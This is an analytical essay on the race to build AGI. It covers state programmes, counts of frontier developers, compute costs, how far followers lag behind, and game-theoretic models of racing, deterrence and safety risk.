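The clearest official call for a sprint came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first of the 32 recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, MeriTalk reported. The commission wanted the Pentagon to give the project top priority for supplies. It also wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, according to The Washington Times (2024).

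The commission defined AGI as a system that would match or beat people in every cognitive domain and outdo "the sharpest human minds at every task". Tong noted in *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* that the proposal stressed partnerships between government and business but gave no specific investment strategy. Such partnerships might do more to strengthen the groups already leading than to add new ones.

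*US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (Axios, 2025) described a broad bipartisan appetite for competing with China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI. More than a year later, *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) described similar agreement at a congressional hearing. However, politicians can want to stay ahead in AI without any belief about AGI, and the US-China commission has pursued other priorities too. Its 2025 report called for a large quantum computing initiative (*Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China*, Breaking Defense, 2025).

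The Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025, has a different purpose. Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes it as an effort led by the Department of Energy to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Washenko (2026), in *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI*, puts its size at $5 billion and reports that several federal agencies are contributing. Even if the government spent all of it in one year, that would be a sixteenth of the $80 billion that Levin and Maas had in mind.

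Officials describe the Genesis Mission in language that makes it sound more like an AGI project than it is. The Department of Energy announced $159 million for 12 projects that would use "Super Intelligence" in research (*Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence*, 2026). One will build a digital copy of a fusion device, another will help design enzymes, and a third will look for better ways to extract rare-earth elements. These teams are applying AI to particular scientific problems, which does not make them competitors in the race to build AGI.

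Chinese policy seems to aim mainly at adoption and independence. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. *Two Loops* (2026), a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission staff paper on Chinese open models, describes how widespread use of AI in factories gives Chinese companies industrial data that foreign rivals lack. Open models need less computing power to deploy, so this advantage depends less and less on having the best chips.

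Independence in AI means making everything from chips to finished models at home. A House committee concluded that Beijing wants "control of the full AI stack", partly to strengthen its military and withstand foreign pressure, according to *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that Chinese state policy and capital support the release of open models to make other countries dependent on them. Both committees want a tougher American policy, so they have some reason to emphasise the threat. Both findings could be true even if Beijing isn't trying to build AGI, although making its own chips would make a later sprint towards AGI easier.

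Other countries have funded their own models, usually to avoid relying on American or Chinese companies. South Korea chose five teams in August 2025 to build national models and planned to eliminate them in stages until two remained. Swiss public institutions released an open model, Apertus, the following month. The European Union supports OpenEuroLLM, a joint project to build open models in European languages. Its budget of about €37 million is less than a thousandth of the cost of a one-year sprint.

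| Programme | Form | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| US Manhattan-style programme | Proposal to Congress | AGI |
| Genesis Mission | $5 billion programme | Using AI in science |
| China's AI Plus | National policy | Adoption |
| Chinese support for chips and open models | State policy and capital | Independence and foreign influence |
| South Korean national models | Contest between five teams | Independence |
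| Apertus and OpenEuroLLM | Public and joint model projects | Independence and open research |

Only the first of these is openly about AGI. A national model project could become a serious contender with far more money, but so far these programmes have added many more AI developers than groups competing to build AGI.

### How governments change the number of groups

A government can increase the number of groups competing by paying part of the cost of entry. In the earlier raffle contest, with a 30% belief in success and AGI five years away, nine groups entered at a cost of $20 billion each. If governments paid half the cost for every group, thirteen would enter. The real increase could be larger, because a government that fears a rival might also fund a national project even if it expects to lose money.

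Foreign governments may then respond. The House Homeland Security Committee's first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative to China's open models, which would either create a new developer or strengthen an existing one. Restrictions can also lead to new or stronger developers. A government that stops a foreign laboratory from renting its country's computers may remove that laboratory from the leading tier for a while, but it also gives the foreign government a reason to build its own chips and fund its own developers.

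But state support can also reduce the number of groups. If subsidies to a few leaders raised the cost of competing from $20 billion to $100 billion, only four groups would enter the same contest. Giving one project priority for chips leaves fewer chips for the others, and long government contracts tend to go to companies that are already large. Officials could also merge companies, or take control of one and direct the rest to supply it.

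Timing probably affects which of these happens. A government that becomes convinced early has years to fund newcomers, as South Korea is trying to do. One that becomes convinced when AGI seems a year away is more likely to back, merge or seize existing groups, because a start-up would be too late. Late belief among officials could therefore reduce the number of groups, even though early belief would have increased it.

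### The case for and against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define racing as acting mainly in order to reach AGI before anyone else. They say the case for racing assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that whoever controls it first gains a decisive strategic advantage, that national security depends on who that is, and that some other country is already racing or will start. Supporters of racing add that AGI could cure diseases and make people richer, so delaying it would do harm. They also think safety researchers need more capable models, both to study and to help with their research.

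The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that a healthy lead would make the United States safer, because it could use some of its lead time for safety work at the most dangerous moment and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that this plan assumes that China would neither attack first nor refuse the terms, and that the American government would choose to use its lead for safety. They also think an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States.

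*Against racing to AGI* makes its argument in steps, and the table shows the payoff to one country at each step. The numbers show only which outcomes are better or worse.

| Step in the argument | Neither races | It races alone | Both race | Only the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race adds catastrophic risks | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
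| Cooperation and deterrence work | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, the country does better by racing, no matter what its rival does. The payoff from both racing then falls because a race leaves less time for safety research, new laws and calming a nuclear crisis. A country committed to speed also gains little from learning that its next model is dangerous, since it will be reluctant to stop.

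The gain from racing alone falls because a small lead may not be decisive, and a rival could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only if "dominant" means strictly better whatever the rival does. In the third row, racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if the rival holds back. Their case therefore depends heavily on the last row, where the benefits of cooperation make mutual restraint the best outcome. If that row's numbers are taken literally, a country should hold back when it thinks its rival is less than two-thirds likely to race.

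So far the rival's decision has been fixed, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mainly argue that racing makes opponents race, because it convinces them that they must race to avoid domination and makes an agreement look impossible. If this effect is strong enough, restraint can be better even with the payoffs in the first row. Suppose a rival is 90% likely to race if the country races. Racing is then worth 2.2 on average, and holding back is worth more if it reduces the rival's chance of racing to below about 27%. With the payoffs in the last row, reducing it to below 76% would be enough.

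Supporters of racing could reasonably doubt that restraint has such a large effect on a government that wants AGI for its own reasons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not say what a country should do if it is certain its opponent will race regardless, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. In 2025 they argued that no real AGI race between states had begun. They noted that governments were investing little in the most advanced models, researchers still moved between countries, and many developers released their models openly.

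In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still thought that China did not appear to be racing to build superintelligence. They also point out that the United States had allowed exports of some powerful Nvidia chips to China, which is hard to explain if the US government was consistently trying to win a race. A secret Chinese project is possible. Levin and Maas thought in 2020 that such a project would at least start persistent rumours because AI research was so open, but leading laboratories now keep much more of their research secret.

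Government restraint may also achieve less than this debate suggests, because companies are already spending on the scale of a national project to build AGI. If a government declines to start a Manhattan Project, those companies will still be racing. To hold back in a way that matters to a foreign rival, the government would have to slow the companies down.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another alternative to racing in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They call it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to a superintelligence that could dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and bomb data centres only as a last resort. Each state would expect this response, so none would try to build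 such a system.

Hendrycks and his co-authors think rivals would have good reason to sabotage the project, because they would lose if it succeeded or if its developers lost control of it. Sabotage would also be much cheaper than winning a race. They warn that without this kind of restraint, officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI because falling behind seemed even worse.

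Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take the idea seriously but doubt that deterrence would last. It works best while training needs large, visible data centres. Better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers do the same training with less hardware, or spread it over many sites. States might also protect their projects so well against hacking that rivals could stop the projects only with missiles. A government that wrongly believed its rival was training a forbidden system might then fire on a nuclear power.

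A threat to attack a rival's AI project must also be believable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a rival's apparently harmless computing, especially while many officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack would be much more likely if it became obvious that the rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Deterrence therefore works only if officials believe in near-term AGI strongly enough to threaten an attack, and that belief could also persuade them to start a sprint to build AGI themselves.

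Better communication could reduce the danger of a mistaken attack. Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) describes a formal dialogue between the US and Chinese governments and an emergency channel for AI incidents. An accused government could use the channel to explain what it was training, but its rival would still need a way to check the explanation.

If deterrence worked, it could keep several groups in contention by stopping the leader from getting far ahead, without requiring any group to merge or shut down. But the groups would have to stay below the level that provokes an attack, and each additional group would give foreign governments another project to watch and possibly misread.

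## How many groups there are and what keeps the leading tier small

Counts of the groups working towards AGI range from three to more than a hundred because people define these groups differently. The high counts include any group that has announced AGI as a goal or raised money for ambitious research, while the low counts include only developers whose models are close to the best. Belief that AGI is near could greatly increase the high counts without adding any groups to the leading tier.

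### Surveys of AGI projects

Baum (2017) tried to list every active AGI project in *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, written for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank. He found 45 projects in 30 countries. The three largest were DeepMind, OpenAI and the Human Brain Project, an academic project in Lausanne.

Three years later, Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, counted 72 projects in 37 countries. This was 60% more projects than in the first survey, mostly because they searched more widely. They used Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code, and they followed up suggestions from readers of the first survey. When they applied the wider search to 2017, they found that 70 projects had been active then,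 so the first survey had missed about 25 of the 27 extra projects. Between 2017 and 2020, 13 projects stopped and 15 started, so the number of active projects grew by two.

The real increase could have been somewhat larger, because some projects work quietly for a year or two before they launch a website. In 2020, the researchers could find projects that had been quiet in 2017, but not those that were still quiet. They counted a project as active if it had shown any activity in the previous three years, so one that closed in 2019 still appeared in the 2020 total.

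The bigger problem is that Fitzgerald and colleagues left out groups that worked only on deep learning, the method behind today's language models, unless those groups said they were trying to build AGI. There were too many to examine one by one. OpenAI and DeepMind qualified because they had stated the goal. Many of the other projects on the list used older approaches, such as programs modelled on the structure of human thought, and two of the four largest projects in 2020 were academic attempts to model the brain. If deep learning leads to AGI, the survey left out many of the groups best placed to become serious contenders.

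The largest project also had more than 100 times as many staff as the smallest, so the total of 72 is a poor measure of how many could have built AGI first.

### Counts by computing power and capability

Another method is to count the developers that have trained a model with at least a certain amount of computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI, looked for models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose "systemic risks". By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 models that met the threshold, from 12 developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Inflection, ByteDance, Huawei, Z.ai and the Saudi oil company Aramco. Another 22 models might have met it.

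Computing power is only a rough guide to which groups are in contention. The list includes an oil company but leaves out DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the strongest Chinese developers, because they trained good models with less computing.

A fixed threshold also becomes easier to pass over time. In 2023, 10^25 FLOP was close to the frontier, since OpenAI had used about twice that to train GPT-4. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to have used ten times the threshold. Epoch AI projected around 30 models trained with that much compute by the start of 2027.

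Distance from the best model is a better test of whether a group belongs in the leading tier. One measure comes from Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the ratings for March 2026: Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. Alibaba and DeepSeek followed with 1,449 and 1,424. If these ratings work like those in chess, DeepSeek's model would win about 39% of votes against Anthropic's. Differences this small may reflect what voters can notice more than which company is closer to AGI.

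The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks, separates the developers more clearly. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, OpenAI had the highest-scoring model, with 159 points. Google, Anthropic and Meta had models within five points of it, and Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai had models within ten. Some models had no score yet, so the number of developers in each range could be higher.

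Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, has the shortest list, describing the frontier in November 2026 as largely a contest between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He sees dozens of Chinese companies making competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan. But he thinks Chinese developers care more about practical applications than about AGI, so many of them may not be competing to build it.

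| Who counts as a group | Date | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AGI projects, in Baum's original search | 2017 | 45 |
| AGI projects, in the wider search by Fitzgerald and colleagues | 2017 | 70 |
| AGI projects, in the same wider search | 2020 | 72 |
| Neolabs, as Leonis defines them | 2026 | 119 |
| Developers with a model above 10^25 FLOP | Mid-2025 | 12 |
| Developers within ten ECI points of the best model | May 2026 | At least 7 |
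| Developers within five ECI points of the best model | May 2026 | At least 4 |
| Developers within 25 Arena points of the best model | March 2026 | 4 |
| Companies in the main contest at the frontier, according to Gul | November 2026 | 3 |

In an earlier example, a group was in the leading tier if the leader was at most twice as capable. If capability doubles every four months, a group in that tier can be at most four months behind. The best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, according to Epoch AI, so a four-month lag is a gap of nearly five points. Meta was just inside that limit in May 2026, and Moonshot was outside it. The scores are uncertain enough that even the ranges for Moonshot and OpenAI overlapped slightly. Still, three to five groups seems a reasonable estimate of the leading tier in 2026, and all of the likely members are American.

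### The cost of staying near the front

Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023. By the third quarter of 2026, it was spending nearly $10 billion every three months, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, or about ninety times its 2023 rate. OpenAI committed to spending roughly $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times its budget for 2025. The average neolab has raised $800 million, which would cover about a week of Anthropic's computing at its third-quarter 2026 rate.

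Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the five largest frontier developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI was using about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and xAI, which has since become part of SpaceX, 0.6 million. The uncertainty ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap a great deal, so either could have been using the most.

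A new group that wanted to match only the fifth of these would need about 615,000 chips. At $30,000 each, they would cost around $18 billion, not counting buildings or electricity. This is close to the $20 billion entry cost in the earlier raffle contest, but the group would be matching a level of computing power that was already out of date. OpenAI's computing power had grown about 17-fold in two years, so a group that bought chips once and then stopped would soon fall behind.

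The price of training a single model understates these costs. Epoch AI quotes Dario Amodei as saying that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of 2024, cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. But developers also pay for experiments to learn how to train the model, including many that fail. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for such work rather than for final training runs. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its total computing to serve its users.

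A group with enough money may still have trouble getting chips. Almost all the computing power behind notable models comes from one chip manufacturer in Taiwan, according to Stanford HAI. New groups can rent chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic do for nearly all of theirs, but they have to compete with the leaders for the same supply. SpaceX rents some of its data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, which suggests that a company with spare chips may earn more by renting them to rivals than by using them to compete.

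Chinese developers face a tighter limit because of American export controls. Huawei's large AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, uses the company's own chips, and Epoch AI estimates that it has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, which belongs to SpaceX. Chinese chips can train a good model. Meituan used only Chinese chips for LongCat 2.0, which reached the top three on the model marketplace OpenRouter within a month. Getting enough of them to run thousands of experiments as well is harder.

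Famous researchers do not guarantee a place near the front. Two models from Mira Murati's Thinking Machines scored 25 and 26 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in October 2026. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compares these scores with 54 to 58 for the top five entries. A model from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi scored 46, although Xiaomi had released its first models only in 2025. Thinking Machines might be focusing on research that the index does not measure, but the comparison suggests that a large company's money and engineers can matter more than a famous founding team.

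The leaders can also pay for new models with revenue from old ones. Anthropic had hoped to reach $30 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 and got there eight months early, according to Axios' *AI's endless game of thrones* (2026). A better model brings in more customers, who help pay for the chips that train the next one. A start-up without customers has to persuade investors to cover the whole cost of each model.

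This advantage is not secure. Several large business customers also told Axios that they avoid long commitments so they can change suppliers. OpenAI's finance chief has privately questioned whether the company could pay for its future computing contracts if revenue did not grow faster. A company can therefore lose its place in the leading tier by contracting for more chips than its customers will pay for, even if its research is going well.

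Parent companies can fund a group while its models are behind. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) describes how xAI and Meta became competitive again with money from businesses unrelated to AGI. xAI is the clearest example of a newcomer that reached the leading tier. Elon Musk announced the plan for it in April 2023, and by March 2026 its best model was only eight Arena points behind Anthropic's. Very few founders could have paid to enter the leading tier that quickly.

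### How followers keep up

Better methods make it cheaper to reach a given level of capability. To see how much this helps a follower, suppose it always has 1/*k* of the leader's computing. Everyone's computing grows by a factor of *g* each year, and better methods reduce the computing needed for a given capability by a factor of *a*. The follower then matches the leader's present capability after

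ln *k* / ln(*g* · *a*) years.

Stanford HAI estimates that computing power has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would be almost two years behind if methods did not improve. If better methods also cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year, which is only an assumption, the follower would be one year behind.

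The best followers have done better than that. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within two ECI points of GPT-5 less than six months after OpenAI released it. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained the model with about an eleventh of the computing used for GPT-5, although the GPT-5 estimate is speculative. DeepSeek trained V3.2, released in December 2025, with about a fifth of the computing that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and V3.2 scored 146 points against 126 for the first version of GPT-4.

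Followers can save money because others have already paid for the failed experiments. If a leader spends $5 billion finding a method and $500 million on the final training run, a follower that learns the method from a published paper may need little more than the $500 million. Even without a paper, it helps to know that a method exists. Leading developers have responded by publishing less. Stanford HAI reports that the most capable models are also the least transparent, and that their developers increasingly withhold training code and dataset sizes.

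The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so anyone can download, run and modify it. This gives followers much more than a method, because a new group can start from a finished model and spend its money on improving it. CAISI (2025), the US government's centre for testing AI, saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the front of open-weight development. Each release reduces the cost of entry for other groups. But the model they start from is usually several months old, and a company that only adapts other people's models is not independently trying to build AGI.

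A follower can also learn from a model whose weights are secret by sending it a very large number of questions and training its own model to give similar answers. This method, called distillation, lets the follower copy some of the results of the leader's research without repeating the research. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names a crackdown on distillation alongside export controls as a reason Chinese laboratories might fall further back. This implies that distillation had been helping them.

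Distillation is better for staying close to the leader than for overtaking it. The follower cannot start until it has access to the stronger model, and the leader can refuse suspicious customers or keep its best model for its own researchers. If leaders stopped selling access to their best models once those models could do AI research, followers would lose this help when they most needed it.

### How far behind the followers are

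In July 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3 made it look as though Chinese developers had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that K3 cost 40% less than Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship model until June, and ranked above it in Arena's text ranking. American officials and executives had taken comfort in estimates that Chinese developers were six to twelve months behind.

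A week after the model's release, British and American government testers published less flattering results. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) had Kimi K3 attempt a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. It reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. The strongest American models gained full control in 20 of 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

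Similar disagreements arose over DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek's own results put it about two months behind the best American models. CAISI (2026) tested it in five fields, using some non-public questions, and found a lag of about eight months. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had about twelve times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. If V4 Pro solved a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

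*How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for a public test, and its questions may accidentally end up in the training data. The private tests are therefore probably a better guide to how well a model would handle new problems, which an AGI would have to do all the time.

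Other measurements come from UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and from several studies listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Source | Followers | What the test covered | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese models | General capability | 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models | General capability | About 3 months |
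| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models | General capability | 4 months |
| UK AISI, 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber ability | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Cyber ability | 6–7 months |

The latest measured lag is six to seven months, though only for cyber ability. In late November, Ahmed reported that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind. There is no clear trend, since UK AISI found that the gap in cyber ability had narrowed from its range of six to ten months through most of 2025, while Epoch AI's figure for general capability rose slightly. Since 2023, the lag of Chinese models has varied between 4 and 14 months. Over a much longer period, DW describes China's lag shrinking from as much as five years to a few months.

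By the earlier formula, a leader seven months ahead can handle tasks about 2.4 times as long as the follower can if the doubling time is 5.5 months, and 3.4 times as long if it is four months. The real gap is larger than these estimates if the leader has a stronger unreleased model, since outside testers can usually compare only public models.

### Two earlier predictions

In 2019, Eli Tyre, who writes about AI risk, argued that more groups would become able to build AGI as time passed. Tyre reasoned that computing gets cheaper every year, so more groups could afford a project that needs a lot of it, and that the field would attract more well-funded teams with excellent researchers. Tyre was fairly confident that DeepMind would build AGI if it arrived within a year. If it arrived in fifteen years, Tyre thought the winner would be much harder to guess, because there would be many strong teams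 and probably none with a lead like DeepMind's.

Tyre was unsure how much the price of computing mattered. If $10,000 of rented computing was already enough for anyone who knew the right method, cheaper chips would make no difference.

About half of the fifteen years have passed, and the prediction about DeepMind looks right. It now has at least two rivals at the same level, one of which did not exist in 2019. The argument about cheaper computing has held up only in part. Matching an old model has become much cheaper, and Epoch AI found that models small enough for a home computer reach the level of a given frontier model within a year. But the leaders have spent far more on each generation, so being first now costs more.

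Tyre's argument treats AGI as a fixed target that gets cheaper to reach. Even if that is true, the first group to reach it will probably be one of the few with the most computing power. Falling costs would then have more effect on how many groups could build AGI a year or two later. That number matters a great deal unless the first group has gained a decisive strategic advantage.

A 2022 forecast reached a different conclusion by looking at a shorter period. The forecasters were 85% confident that if AGI arrived before 2030, an organisation already trying to build it would be responsible. They thought there were fewer than 15 such companies, and ranked OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely to succeed, followed by the other technology giants and then recent start-ups such as Adept, Inflection and Character. They argued that a large model depends on years of accumulated code and know-how,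 which a newcomer could not reproduce in a couple of years. If AGI came after 2030, they thought more than 50 companies might be in the race by then.

Nobody can settle the forecast until AGI arrives or 2030 passes, but the leading companies in late 2026 all existed when the forecasters wrote. They were also right to doubt the start-ups they named, since Adept, Inflection and Character all struggled to stay independent. They did not name Anthropic, which would have been a serious omission if they had been listing favourites. xAI is the main challenge to their reasoning, because it started from nothing in 2023 and reached the leading tier in less than three years. A newcomer with enough money could evidently acquire the know-how faster than the forecasters expected.

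The forecasters' figure of fewer than 15 also depends on what counts as trying to build AGI. Fitzgerald and colleagues had found 72 projects two years earlier, so by that count the number of groups had passed 50 long before 2030. The forecasters evidently meant companies that could train very large models. By that standard they were close, since Epoch AI found 12 developers above its threshold in 2025. Those 12 included xAI and Aramco, neither of which would have been an obvious choice in 2022.

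### Many entrants and few leaders

When progress is gradual and many people expect AGI soon, many groups should compete, with several in the leading tier. The record since 2022 fits this fairly well, but the leading tier has grown much less than the number of entrants. The small leading tier is closer to Naudé and Dimitri's prediction that there would never be many teams. They did not predict the many weaker groups, however, because in their model even a slightly weaker team normally stays out. Revenue, investors' hopes of selling a start-up and the chance to copy the leaders still give weaker groups a reason to enter.

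Rising costs probably explain much of the difference between the two numbers. The record looks most like the version of the raffle contest in which the entry cost is a fixed share of the prize. In that version, stronger belief raises spending but not the number of groups. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown about ninetyfold in three years, while the leading tier has gained perhaps two or three members since 2020.

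It is much harder to say how much of this is due to belief and how much to the pace of progress, because both have risen since 2022 and each reinforces the other. Growth in the number of entrants while models stood still would have pointed to belief, and growth while investors remained sceptical would have pointed to progress and revenue, but neither happened.

From 2017 to 2020, the number of AGI projects barely changed, even though AI was improving. Few people outside the field expected AGI soon, so this is consistent with entry depending mainly on belief that AGI is near. But the evidence is weak, because the surveys excluded most deep learning groups, where any growth would probably have appeared.

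China offers another weak test, which suggests something different. Its developers could see the same progress as everyone else, and dozens entered even though, according to Gul, they were less interested in AGI than American companies were. Ordinary commercial motives may therefore be enough to produce many capable followers, some of which could later decide to compete for AGI. Export controls and state support also set China apart, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of belief.

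There is no recorded example of sudden progress so far. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen in a nearly straight line since September 2024, and rivals have had time to respond to each new model. Nobody knows yet how many of the current leaders would stay competitive after a jump that none of them could quickly copy.

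## How the number of groups changes the risk each one takes

Several groups near the frontier could be more dangerous than one for two reasons. Each group that builds AGI is another chance for something to go badly wrong, and each may cut corners because it has rivals. Simple arithmetic describes the first effect. The second depends on how groups respond to competition, and not all economists who model it find that more rivals make each group more reckless.

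### Repeated chances

Suppose every project to build AGI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one of *n* projects causes one is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 14% for three projects and 40% for ten. The total risk grows with the number of projects even though no project becomes more careless.

The argument assumes that one bad AGI is enough to cause a disaster. It would be weaker if several well-behaved AGIs could contain a bad one, as people who think several powers are safer than one tend to expect. It also assumes that every project ends up running a dangerous system. If the first AGI ended the race, only the winner's 5% risk would count, and ten projects would be no more dangerous than one.

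The most doubtful assumption is that the projects' risks are independent, as it was for AGIs that might share human values. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) points out that developers' methods are becoming more alike. Suppose there is a 2.5% chance of a flaw that affects every project, and the rest of each project's risk is its own. Each project still has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, but the chance that at least one does is 10% for three projects instead of 14%, and 25% for ten instead of 40%. If the whole 5% came from a shared flaw, extra projects would add no risk.

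Fudenberg and Koh assume something close to this last case. In their model, the danger depends only on how advanced the leader's technology is, as if a disaster happens when AI crosses some unknown level of capability. A rival just behind the leader adds no danger directly, but it can give the leader a reason to go further.

Developers may also be tempted to release their systems sooner if those systems are similar to their rivals'. Choi and colleagues model two firms that can each release an AI immediately or spend more time testing it. The firm that releases first wins a larger share of the market. This advantage matters most if the rival's AI is also safe, because a firm with an unsafe AI would not remain a competitor. The more similar the two systems are, the more likely one is to be safe if the other is, so releasing first becomes more attractive. Shared methods could therefore lead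 to fewer separate risks of catastrophe but make each one larger.

But if one firm's release reveals whether the other's AI is safe, each may prefer to let the other go first. In the model, a firm can prevent further harm by withdrawing an unsafe AI after release. That may be impossible with AGI, in which case waiting for a rival to make the first mistake would offer much less protection.

### Skill, safety and enmity

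*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams can get ahead by skimping on precautions. The paper appeared in a journal in 2016, and later models of AI races often start from it.

Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The losers' safety levels don't affect the risk, because they never finish an AI.

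The number *μ* determines how much skill matters. A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution. That can make up for almost any lack of skill if *μ* is 1, but if *μ* is 5, a much more skilled team is unlikely to lose to a reckless one.

A team also has a level of enmity, *e*, which measures how much it minds losing to a rival. Its own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − *e*. A team with an enmity of 0 does not care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

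Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its safety level while the others keep theirs. They consider three cases, which differ in what the teams know.

In the first case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety level *s* by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of a rival is worth *s* · *e*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that event it is now *ε* likelier to cause a disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *s* · *e*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

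*s* = *μ*/(*e* · *n*),

or 1 if that is smaller. An extra team reduces everyone's chance of winning, so each team has less to lose by cutting corners.

In the second case, each team knows only its own capability, *x*. It chooses a safety level of *x*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), again capped at 1. The most capable team still wins, and weak teams take the most risk. With an enmity of 0.5, a team whose capability is 1 chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four.

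In the third case, everyone knows everyone's capability, so the leader needs only enough speed to discourage the runner-up. Its safety level is its lead in capability divided by the enmity *e*, up to 1. Suppose enmity is 0.5 and the leader is 0.3 points ahead, so its safety level is 0.6. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to drop to 0.3, which would give it a 30% chance of a success worth 1. Letting the leader win gives it a 60% chance of a success worth 0.5, so the expected value is 0.3 either way. More teams make the race more dangerous here because the top two are likely to be closer in capability.

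The table applies the paper's formulas to two teams and to five, with an enmity of 0.5.

| What each team knows | Importance of skill (*μ*) | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 1 | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 1 | 42% | 67% |
| Nobody's capability | 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 5 | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 5 | 10% | 22% |

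Extra teams lower the risk in only one row, where skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. A team with a given level of skill is still less careful when it has more rivals, but the winner is usually skilled enough not to need to be reckless.

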